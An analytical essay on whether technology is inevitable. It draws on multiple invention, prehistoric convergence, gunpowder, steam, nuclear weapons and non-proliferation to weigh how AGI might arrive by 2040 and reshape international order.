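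A collection of examples can't show how often people independently make the same invention, so Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from a list of about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build one. For 72, or 38 per cent of the full list, more than one person succeeded or came close. Potter tried to exclude copies, but this was sometimes hard. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, for example, but Hancock apparently started after studying a sample of Goodyear's.

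Multiples are much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists normally deposit a finished model confidentially in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had independently done the same work, even if one team was beaten to publication. This happened for only 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. But papers on those proteins received 26 citations on average over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others, which suggests that important problems attract more people.

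Clancy uses rates like these to estimate what would happen if the first discoverer had never lived. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will make it in twenty years. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an important problem, the chance that nobody will make it falls to 12 per cent. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance people see only afterwards. The law professor Mark Lemley adds, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that inventions with a single inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment.

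Several rich companies want to build AGI, so the failure of any one of them probably wouldn't prevent it. Past cases of people independently making the same invention don't support a stronger conclusion than this.

Simultaneous discoveries don't show that a different history would have produced the same ones. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. If Darwin had drowned on his voyage, Wallace would have published the theory. But the two men shared a language, a scientific tradition and the influence of Malthus's book, so their agreement doesn't show what biologists would have thought in a world without Victorian natural history.

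Lists of multiples also leave out inventions that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the number of discoverers per case followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, treats this as a sign of inevitability in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). However, a Poisson distribution also has a share of cases with no discoverer at all. Suppose that the number of successful inventors follows this distribution with the same average, *m*, for every possible invention. Among the inventions that somebody made, the share with two or more inventors is then

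(1 − *e*^(−*m*) − *me*^(−*m*)) ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*m*))

Potter's 38 per cent implies that *m* is about 0.9, so nobody made about 41 per cent (*e*^(−*m*)) of possible inventions. Using all 105 of his cases instead of the 72 gives about 24 per cent. These figures are very rough, because counting inventors who gave up when they heard of a rival's success would raise the average, and people may still make the missing inventions later. But the same evidence that makes discovery look like a matter of chance also suggests that many possible inventions were not made.

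### The same idea in different hands

During the Second World War, six teams of physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States worked out the same formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Secrecy kept most of the teams from communicating, though they had read the same journals until shortly before. Kelly reports that four of the teams treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, including the one that built the bomb.

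The transistor is a similar case. Two German physicists working for Westinghouse in Paris invented one independently, within months of Bell Laboratories in the United States. According to Kelly's earlier essay *Progression of the Inevitable*, France preferred to spend its science budget on nuclear power instead of modernising its telephones. Westinghouse saw no French market for transistors and closed the laboratory, while the United States invested heavily in semiconductors. France therefore did not develop the industry, even though it had the invention at about the same time. Kelly accepts that the details of an inevitable invention can matter more to people than its inevitability.

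### Separate continents

Better evidence of convergence comes from prehistory, when oceans kept some societies apart for thousands of years. People seem to have invented farming independently about six times. Hunters in South America and Southeast Asia both developed blowguns with padded, poisoned darts, and they held the pipe in the same odd way, with two hands close to the mouth.

Kelly also compared the order in which inventions appeared, using the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. Twenty-two of them also arose in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly calculated a correlation of 0.93 between the sequences in the first three regions and 0.85 when he added the Americas. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. He concluded that technology develops in essentially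 the same direction every time.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The catalogue includes only inventions made in at least three regions, so it leaves out the best evidence of divergence, which is inventions made in one region or none. It also spans millions of years. Stone flakes are so much older than sewing that the two will appear in the same order in every region, and pairs like this raise the correlation but are little evidence that history would repeat itself. People could also walk between Africa, Europe and Asia, so some inventions may have spread between regions instead of being invented separately.

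Logic also explains part of the order, since nobody can make an axe before making a blade. Kelly knows this, and relies on sequences that logic doesn't explain. One of his examples, that metalwork always follows pottery, is wrong, because people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered tools out of natural copper thousands of years before anyone there made pots. Smelting metal from ore usually comes after pottery because it needs a fire about as hot as a potter's kiln.

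Mechanize's founders rely instead on how alike the Aztec and Spanish social hierarchies were after more than ten thousand years of separation. The resemblance is striking and deserves some weight. But the Aztecs had no iron tools, horses or wheeled vehicles. The Spanish landed in 1519, and they and their local allies, helped by smallpox, took the Aztec capital little more than two years later. Even if every society would eventually have developed the same technology, the Spanish arrived before the Aztecs had developed it.

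### Inventions that came late or not at all

The Mesoamericans did know about wheels. Archaeologists at Tres Zapotes in Mexico dug up 35 toy-sized figurines and 12 painted clay discs that were wheels for some of them, according to a passage by Charles Mann in the Zero Waste Institute's *1491, The Book, by Charles Mann*. Yet nobody in the region seems to have built a cart. The usual explanation, which Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* also gives, is that Mesoamerica had no horses or oxen to pull one. This is a good explanation for the lack of ox-carts, but not for the lack of wheelbarrows, which need only a person. Europeans, who had wheels and oxen for thousands of years, also did without wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, about a thousand years after the Chinese began using them.

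Another invention that came late is the flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733. It let a weaver send the thread across the loom by jerking a cord, instead of passing it from hand to hand. People had woven cloth for thousands of years, and the device needs little more than wood and string. One explanation for the delay is that faster weaving had little value when it took several spinners to supply one weaver. But spinning was still slow in 1733, and the shuttle also saved money by letting one weaver make broad cloth, which had usually needed two.

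The uneven adoption of movable type has a better material explanation. Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Germany. A Chinese printer needed type for thousands of different characters, whereas Gutenberg needed only a few hundred kinds of type. Most Chinese printers found it cheaper to keep carving whole pages into wood, and they did so until the nineteenth century. So two societies had the same basic invention, but it transformed printing in only one of them.

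Long waits also occur in modern science. One example is the maser, the forerunner of the laser. According to Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. This counts against the claim by Mechanize's founders that people usually discover a technology soon after its prerequisites exist.

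A determinist can explain many of these cases by differences in animals, writing systems or wages. But if Mexico had no carts because it had no oxen, then technology develops differently in different surroundings, and there is no single path that every society must take. Such explanations support only the idea that technical change has causes, which hardly anyone disputes.

The other common reply is that premodern societies are a poor guide to ours. Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* examines several ways of deciding which civilisations count as properly technological, and finds none that would justify ignoring the rest. Defining a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and an army makes it circular to conclude that all civilisations converged on them. Judging societies by what survives is also misleading. In the second century the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall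 in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down. One could count only the societies that helped bring about the industrial revolution, but historians disagree about what caused it. Coal, population, printing and a culture of improvement are all candidates, and each would make different earlier inventions relevant.

Maas also argues that slower change can make a society more useful to study, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next arrives. He is right that nobody should dismiss these cases in advance, but modern companies and governments watch each other closely, and a useful invention can spread around the world in months. The wheelbarrow is therefore better evidence of how long everyone might overlook a good idea than of how long China could go without an invention it had seen working in California.

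### The delay of neural networks

Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, were also delayed for a long time. In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost because it didn't suit them.

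Several researchers independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s. By 1989 a network trained this way could read handwritten digits. But a neural network needs a vast number of simple calculations that can run at the same time, and ordinary processors did their calculations largely one after another. Graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games, turned out to be good at running them together. In 2012 a neural network trained on two gaming cards won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

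The type of chip was only part of the reason for the delay. No computer of 1989 could have trained a network of that size in a reasonable time, and the large collection of labelled photographs that it learned from did not exist until 2009. Ordinary processors were also improving, so neural networks would probably have succeeded eventually without video games, though it could easily have taken several more years. Backpropagation was a multiple discovery, which by the usual reasoning made it inevitable, but that did little to determine when anyone would get much use out of it.

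### Clancy's case for contingency, and its limits

Clancy starts with small-scale versions of Gould's experiment, in which an event such as the First World War changes what researchers do. As his companion article *How common is independent discovery?* explains, scientific journals from enemy countries began to arrive more than a year late during the war, and most international conferences with speakers from both sides stopped. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent.

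The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger used this split to test whether scientists on each side would keep making the same discoveries. They translated the titles of papers into English and measured statistically how similar their topics were, comparing each paper with the five closest from its own side and the five closest from the enemy's. Each year of the war, papers became less similar to the enemy's, compared with those from their own side. The drift stopped after the war, but the two groups did not fully converge again.

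The study shows that scientists who lose contact soon work on different things, but not that they would never have reached each other's main results. Titles reveal topics but not findings, the separation lasted only a few years, and the war itself gave the two sides different problems to solve.

The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for longer. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that when Soviet ideas arrived after the Soviet Union collapsed, they made little difference to the total number of American mathematics papers or how often others cited them. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain earlier, or that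 mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

His next argument is that people have probably tried only a tiny part of what is technologically possible. Most inventions combine existing parts, and the number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as parts are added. A hundred components can form about 75 million different sets of five. If a thousand teams each tried a new set every day, they would need about 206 years to try them all. Adding just ten more components would raise the number of sets by 63 per cent, and every successful combination can itself become a component. Like the first colour to get ahead in an urn, some of the technologies people do try gain an early lead by accident and keep it.

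Clancy doubts that a rerun of history would produce machines we would hardly recognise. Most of those 75 million combinations would be useless, and if the useful ones are few, different societies may find the same ones. Nature also has the same regularities everywhere, and people can discover them by many routes. Anyone who experiments enough with wires and magnets can find that a moving magnet produces a current. Inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and reject bad combinations without building them.

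Clancy concludes that people can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to arrive eventually in one form or another. He weighed many kinds of evidence, and someone else could weigh it differently. Still, his conclusion fits the cases well. Farming arose on several continents, while the wheelbarrow took about a thousand years longer to catch on in Europe than in China.

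### What a delay means for 2040

Determinists can accept nearly all of this if they are thinking in centuries. Kelly cites Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, who thought that without Einstein somebody else would have discovered relativity, but at least ten years later. For Kelly this shows that even the greatest genius can get only slightly ahead of the inevitable, but ten years is most of the time left before 2040.

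Suppose a technology has the same chance of arriving each year. The table gives the probability that it will have arrived after fourteen years (in 2040) and after a century.

| Chance of arriving each year | Within 14 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35% | 95% |
| 10% | 77% | more than 99.9% |
| 30% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

In the middle row, the technology is practically certain to arrive within a century but has a nearly one in four chance of not existing in 2040. A policy that cut the annual chance from 10 per cent to 3 would hardly change the chance of arrival by 2126, but would reduce the chance by 2040 from 77 per cent to 35.

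With so many people trying to build AGI, the bottom row may be closer to the truth. Slowing AGI down would then be much harder, since even halving the annual chance of its arrival to 15 per cent would leave a 90 per cent chance that it arrives by 2040. But the order of events could still matter a great deal, including whether defences come before the weapons they are meant to stop and which country gets the technology first. The first American and Soviet atomic bomb tests look simultaneous on a timeline of the past thousand years, but the United States was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one it had built with help from spies.

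## Whether past technologies dictated the international order of their time

In April 1949, the United States promised to defend eleven other countries while it alone had the atomic bomb. It could have used its monopoly very differently, so even a technology that is bound to arrive may not determine how states deal with one another. If a technology dictated the order of its time, much the same order would appear wherever states had it. One can check whether this was true of past technologies, how long their effects took to appear, and which decisions changed those effects.

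The image of technology as an open door, which Allan Dafoe thinks leaves out competition, comes from the medieval historian Lynn White. Roland (2009) defends it in *War and Technology*. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States built long-range bombers, while the main powers of continental Europe concentrated on fighters to protect their armies. Roland also cites the war chariot, which dominated the Near East for centuries but lost that position within about a hundred years of the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BC. But the chariot supports Dafoe's point about competition at least as well. By Roland's own account, states either adopted chariots or stopped competing, and one explanation for the chariot's decline is that infantry with iron weapons could beat it.

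Walton (2019) warns in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that historians of war can fall into determinism without saying so, especially when they write about military revolutions.

### Gunpowder

The best-known theory of this kind began with a lecture that the historian Michael Roberts gave in Belfast in 1955. Parker (2022) recounts in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* that Roberts saw four changes in European warfare between 1560 and 1660. Firepower replaced the lance and the pike, some armies grew tenfold, commanders needed new strategies to use such large forces, and war had a greater effect on politics and society.

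Guns affected the state mostly by making war more expensive. Medieval walls could not withstand good cannon, so rulers built low, thick fortresses, and an enemy needed a large army to besiege one. Rulers needed taxes and officials to pay large armies regularly, and a lord with one castle could not raise enough money to compete.

In 1988 Parker extended the argument to the rest of the world. He argued that innovations in land and naval warfare let fairly small groups of Europeans control more than a third of the world's land by 1775 and dominate all its oceans.

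Even on Parker's account, this took about two hundred years. Cannon that could smash walls appeared in the 1430s, fortresses that could resist them in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s, and volleys of musket fire in the 1590s. He thinks these developments first came together in 1632 at the battle of Lützen in Saxony.

Societies with the same weapons also had very different political orders. Japanese soldiers fired muskets in volleys in the 1560s, a generation before the Dutch did, and Japan then became a single, largely closed country under the shoguns. The Ottomans and Mughals used gunpowder to rule huge empires, while Europe stayed divided among states that fought constantly. Within Europe, similar armies served a republic in the Netherlands and an absolute monarchy in France. Some three hundred small territories survived inside the Holy Roman Empire until about 1800, protected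 more by law and rivalry among their neighbours than by their own guns. Cannon made it harder for local lords to defy a king from behind a wall, but they did not determine how kings ruled or how many kingdoms there were.

J. C. Sharman disputes the claim that a military revolution explains European expansion. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that the features that defined the revolution in Europe were missing from expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Tiny forces did most of the conquering, without the massed musketeers of European battlefields. He thinks Europeans succeeded before industrialisation because they found local allies and, above all, deferred to powerful states.

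Good evidence supports this. Kinkel (2019), reviewing Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, reports that European armies lost to the Ottomans more often than they won. In 1662 the Dutch surrendered their main fortress on Taiwan to a Chinese army. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon. The third of the world's land that Parker cites also consisted largely of Siberia and the Americas, which had few people or had lost most of them to disease. It did not include China, which had about a third of the world's population.

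Sharman's argument is weaker for India in the late eighteenth century. Local allies were essential to the company's victory at Plassey in 1757, where it beat a far larger army with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, after bribing one of the enemy's commanders. But the company had drilled its Indian soldiers in the European way, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. Its warships also helped it defeat the state of Mysore. The theory of a military revolution emphasises training, taxes and ships, even if the muskets on both sides were much alike.

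### Steam, railways and the telegraph

Technology made a much clearer difference after 1800. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, Headrick cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 per cent in 1914. He argued that steamboats, steamships, rifles, quinine and the telegraph gave them the means to expand, whereas most historians had explained the expansion by the motives of missionaries, merchants and politicians.

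Steam gunboats, quinine and the telegraph each removed an obstacle to European expansion. Steam gunboats could go up rivers that sailing warships could not enter. Quinine protected Europeans from malaria, which had kept them out of most of Africa. Fever killed about a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841, but none died on another in 1854, whose members took quinine regularly. A letter from Britain to India took five to eight months by sailing ship around 1830, while after 1870 a telegram could arrive within hours.

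Steam power changed world politics faster than gunpowder had, but still slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, British steam gunboats fought in China in the early 1840s, and the European powers divided most of Africa in the 1880s and 1890s. Diplomacy did much to shape that division. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, then shared out nearly the whole continent without fighting a war among themselves.

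Headrick considers technology necessary but not sufficient to explain this expansion. Countries that faced the same technology fared differently. Japan copied it and became an imperial power, whereas Egypt tried to industrialise in the early nineteenth century and failed. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army in 1896. These countries had some choice, but much less than Mughal India had in the 1680s, because a state that did not respond to steam power and rifles would probably lose its independence.

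The empires also collapsed while their technology was still improving. After 1945, France, the Soviet Union and the United States lost wars on the ground to several poorer opponents despite having complete control of the air. Headrick concludes that greater power over nature does not always bring power over people. Rebels could by then get modern weapons too, and voters in Paris and Washington grew tired of the wars.

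In January 1904 the British geographer Halford Mackinder argued in *The Geographical Pivot of History* that ships had favoured the maritime powers for four centuries, but that railways would now strengthen whoever held the interior of Europe and Asia, which was then Russia. If that power expanded to the coasts, it could build fleets with the resources of a continent, and "the empire of the world would then be in sight". Engelsberg Ideas' *The Eurasian Century, Part I*, notes that Russia produced fifty times as much coal in 1900 as in 1860 and that the Trans-Siberian Railway was complete in 1904.

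Mackinder also argued that railways had an economic advantage over ships. Goods that travel by sea usually need loading or unloading four times (at the factory, at two ports and at the warehouse), but a railway truck can run straight from factory to warehouse. He thought it inevitable that a vast economy would develop inland, out of reach of ocean trade.

Mackinder's forecast did not come true. Japan attacked Russia two weeks after the lecture and won, partly because a single railway line could not supply Russia's army well enough. Within fourteen years of the forecast, Russia had also lost a war to Germany and gone through two revolutions. The Soviet Union came closer to what he feared when it controlled eastern Europe and allied with China in 1950, but the two countries fell out within about ten years.

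Cheaper shipping invalidated the economic argument. In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a ship by hand cost nearly six dollars a ton, and the first container ship cut this to about 16 cents. More than 80 per cent of world trade by volume now goes by sea.

Mackinder said that the balance of power also depended on the number, equipment and organisation of the competing peoples. He expected the maritime powers to join forces against an alliance of Germany and Russia, and named Korea as a place where navies might support armies on the mainland, as the American navy did in 1950. The journalist Leo Amery may have made the best forecast of the evening. He said in the discussion that air travel would make location less important and that the strongest industrial and scientific powers would win.

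### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest candidate for a technology that shaped the world order by itself. In the 1980s the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz argued that these weapons had made war between great powers nearly pointless. If each side can still destroy the other's cities after suffering a surprise attack, neither can win, and even a reckless government can see this in advance.

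In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon uses North Korea to show how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. Its population is about 2 per cent of China's and 7 per cent of America's. Before 1945, a state like that would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue may win even if it is weaker.

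John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to this peace. In his view, the United States and the Soviet Union were broadly satisfied with what they had after 1945, and both remembered how terrible a conventional world war was. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from the fiftieth and fifth floors of a building. The higher fall is worse, but hardly anyone who enjoys life would risk either.

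The length of the peace between great powers suggests that something changed. They have not fought each other in the 73 years since the Korean War, in which China fought the United States. If such wars used to begin once every 20 years on average, and that rate had not changed, the chance of none in 73 years would be about 3 per cent (*e*^(−73/20)). If they used to begin once every 40 years, it would be 16 per cent. These figures don't show whether the cause was the bomb, the memory of 1945, or American alliances.

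Jervis had a good reply to Mueller, though. Governments have often started wars because they expected to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did in 1914 despite knowing how destructive modern weapons were. But a government can hardly persuade itself that it will win a nuclear war against an enemy that can retaliate. The bomb probably made the peace more secure, although the near-disasters of 1962 and 1983 suggest that luck helped too.

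Nuclear weapons had little to do with the founding of the alliances and institutions of the time. Delegates had designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by July 1944, and signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945. The first atomic test took place on 16 July 1945, so most of those delegates had not heard of the bomb at the time. NATO dates from April 1949, four months before the first Soviet test. Its founders worried mainly about Soviet armies and the weakness of western Europe, and they could have had both worries without nuclear weapons.

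Nuclear weapons made NATO cheaper to maintain. From 1953 President Eisenhower relied on nuclear threats partly because matching Soviet forces with conventional troops would have cost much more. But governments with the bomb made different choices about the alliance. Britain stayed in NATO's military command, while France, which had tested its own bomb in 1960, left in 1966. The Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe in 1989 and dissolved in 1991, when it still had tens of thousands of warheads. Nuclear weapons have coexisted with an American monopoly on them, a contest between two superpowers and a period of American predominance.

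The nuclear bomb changed war faster than gunpowder and steam did. Within fifteen to twenty years of the first test, each superpower could reliably destroy the other. The bomb also ruled out more options than the earlier technologies had. No political decision in Washington could have made it safe to conquer the Soviet Union in 1970.

### The slow spread of general-purpose technologies

Technology can change who is powerful through the economy as well as through weapons. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks how industrial revolutions helped some countries overtake others economically. He thinks a country gains more from quickly spreading a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy than from leading the newest industries and collecting the profits, which is the usual explanation. Spreading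 a technology this widely requires large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians.

In his first case, Britain became the leading economy between about 1780 and 1840. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. In the second, the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, while American colleges trained mechanical engineers who spread machine tools from one industry to the next. The system of interchangeable parts fits this pattern well, since it began in France but mainly benefited the United States.

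The third case is a transition that did not happen. In the 1980s Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. But American businesses used computers more widely, and American universities trained more people in software. Japan fell further behind in the 1990s.

All of this took decades:

| Technology | Early milestone | Wide economic effect | Lag |
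|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Largest contribution to productivity after 1850 | About 80 years |
| Interchangeable parts in the United States | In regular use at government armouries by the 1840s | Mass production of cars, 1913 | About 70 years |
| Electricity in the United States | First public power stations, 1882 | Half of factory power by about 1920 | About 40 years |
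| Computers in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | Faster productivity growth from 1995 | About 25 years |

Three cases are not many, and each has other explanations. Japan's property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, and Britain had cheap coal and a large navy. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, that he was not offering a complete explanation of Britain's rise, but asking how technology drove it, if it did. The long lags are better established than the ranking of causes, because they appear whichever country one studies.

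His theory is also about economic leadership, which is only part of a world order. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's. Politics then added another thirty years to the lag, as the United States stayed out of the League of Nations and did not lead an international order until the 1940s.

If AI took as long as computers did to raise productivity, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, its main effect would begin around 2047. But these lags have been getting shorter, and an office that already has computers can use AI without new wires or factories. More than a billion people used AI by 2026.

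Even so, Fearon gives a reason to expect delay. An AGI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but somebody must still build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of disputes among people who want different things. He suspects the most important military effect of AGI will depend on which country reorganises its defence industry best. This is close to Ding's view, and if it is right, governments would have a good deal to decide.

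Both arguments assume that people do the work of adapting to a new technology. Steam engines could not train mechanics, and computers in 1990 could not reorganize the offices that used them. AI that can do an engineer's work could relieve much of the shortage of skilled labour that used to slow adoption, but it could not so easily remove delays caused by laws, construction and people who refuse to change. Expecting AI to spread in five years instead of twenty-five therefore means assuming that most of the old delay came from a shortage of skill.

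### How AI compares

The table compares AI with the three earlier cases.

| | Time until it reshaped world politics | Cost | How easily rivals could copy it | Who owned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | About two centuries in Europe | Low for a musket, high for a fortress | Fairly easily | Rulers and trading companies |
| Steam and telegraph | About a century for steam | Low for a rifle, high for a railway or cable | Easy to buy, hard to manufacture | Mostly companies, with state support |
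| Nuclear weapons | 15 to 20 years | Very high | With difficulty: nine states have them after 81 years | Governments |
| AI | Too early to tell | Very high to train the best models, low to run a copy | Often within months | Mostly companies |

AI is more like gunpowder than the bomb in how easily it can be copied. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) reported in *AI and Geopolitics* that the experts they consulted agreed China was unlikely to catch up with the United States in AI breakthroughs. By December 2026, however, China's best models were only some months behind. The same experts thought China might do better at building AI into its workplaces and weapons, which would matter more according to Ding's theory.

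AI differs from gunpowder in how much labour it may require. Each musket needed a soldier to fire it, so a ruler who wanted more firepower had to recruit and tax more subjects. Some parliaments gained a share in government in return for the money. AI could reduce a ruler's need for both soldiers and taxpayers.

Steam and the telegraph are the closest parallel to AI in terms of ownership. Around 1900 British companies owned well over half of the world's undersea cables, and when war came in 1914 Britain cut Germany's within a day. The East India Company shows how much power a private company could hold, since it ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. Pavel and colleagues describe four possible futures for AI, in which American companies, the American government, Chinese organisations or an international consortium take the lead. The same software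 could support any of these very different world orders. Telegraph cables could not help to design their successors, so the parallel fails where AI helps to design better AI.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has anything like a cable that a government can cut. Pavel and colleagues argue that it lacks the chokepoints that help governments control nuclear materials, since data and computing power are widely available. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that the most advanced chips are expensive and come from few suppliers, so governments could track where they are and how much computation they do. These views can both be right, because training a leading model takes a vast number of scarce chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

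Nuclear weapons are a misleading analogy for AI in several ways, though politicians and analysts use this one more than any other. AI has thousands of ordinary uses rather than one dramatic one. It would also be harder to detect a rival's progress, because American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, whereas building AGI would cause no explosion to alert other governments.

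Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. If nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, governments may badly misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a long period of doubt. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors will neglect safety and security to save time.

The Cold War gives Kreps some support. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this belief encouraged an American build-up. But satellite photographs corrected the mistake in 1961, so no one had to finish the arms race to learn who was ahead. Better inspection could provide the clarity Kreps wants while avoiding the haste that worries Brundage.

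Fearon also rejects the comparison, because he doubts that AGI would let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. A state that feared an AI attack on its command system could disconnect that system more thoroughly from outside networks. A state facing a perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. He admits he has no answer if AGI can brainwash or blackmail the people in charge.

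A country can be safe from invasion and still have no say in the international rules. Britain shaped the nineteenth-century order mostly through trade, finance and telegraph cables, without needing to be able to invade Russia. A country far ahead in AI might similarly decide which standards others use and who can buy the best systems.

In all three cases, technology changed which international orders were possible and what resources each required, and people chose among them through politics. Gunpowder left the most choice, while steam power left little to countries without industry. Nuclear weapons made it almost impossible to conquer a state that had them, but left governments a great deal of choice about allies and rules. By 2040, a country might be unable to remain a leading power without using AI widely. Even then, governments could have as much to decide about alliances, inspection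 and ownership as they did in the 1940s.

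## Whether states have ever given up a powerful technology

Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could develop or use. Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of restraint because they make even a weak state fairly safe from invasion. If most countries that could have built the bomb chose not to, competition does not always force states to adopt a technology that would make them stronger.

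### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He thought a president in the 1970s might have to face as many as 25. Carl Robichaud writes in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that a month earlier Kennedy had received a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. It named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India and South Africa built it later, and the other four never did.

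Kennedy's forecast for 1975 implied about one new nuclear state a year. Three countries became nuclear states between 1963 and 1975, counting India, which held its first test in 1974. South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have followed since. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, leaving nine nuclear states.

In *Paths Untaken*, an essay for Verfassungsblog (2022), Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts some 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 17 that launched one, and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. So about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never acquired it, but most of those that launched a programme did. The decisions that limited the spread usually came early, before a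 government had spent much or told its generals it was committed. Some of the 14 countries that never launched a programme may have had little more than an idea to give up.

Allies of the superpowers had a good reason to stop pursuing the bomb. Robichaud describes a transaction in which they had to forgo their own nuclear weapons in return for protection by American or Soviet ones. Under the 1968 treaty, countries without nuclear weapons formally promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they were promised help with nuclear power, and the nuclear states made a vague commitment to disarm. The early treaty was a weak barrier, which Robichaud compares to a white picket fence. France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out, and inspectors could check only the sites that governments declared.

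India's nuclear test alarmed governments, and exporters responded by drawing up a list of equipment they would sell only under IAEA inspection and agreeing on guidelines for other sensitive sales. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasises that the United States and the Soviet Union kept suppliers from competing for customers, and warns that the conditions that made this possible may be eroding.

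Governments also used threats. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A cross-national analysis by Robison found that other states are more likely to attack a state the closer it gets to acquiring the bomb, and that the risk falls sharply once it succeeds. The risk of attack is a reason not to start a programme, but it also encourages governments that have already started one to finish quickly.

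Civil nuclear power did less to spread nuclear weapons than people had feared. A country with reactors has more of the skills and materials it needs for a weapon, but outsiders are also more likely to detect a secret programme there, and sanctions would do the country more harm. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes these effects largely to the policies of people who worried that nuclear power would spread weapons. Their fear therefore helped to prevent what they predicted, because it led them to use the leverage they had. Kennedy's forecast may have had the same effect, since he offered it as a reason to keep negotiating.

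For West Germany and Japan, an American promise to defend them replaced nuclear weapons fairly well, so a political arrangement can sometimes substitute for a technology. This counts against the view of Barnett and colleagues that nuclear weapons have no substitute. Sweden is harder for determinists to explain, because it was neutral and gave up its nuclear weapons programme anyway, although its leaders probably expected some American help in a war.

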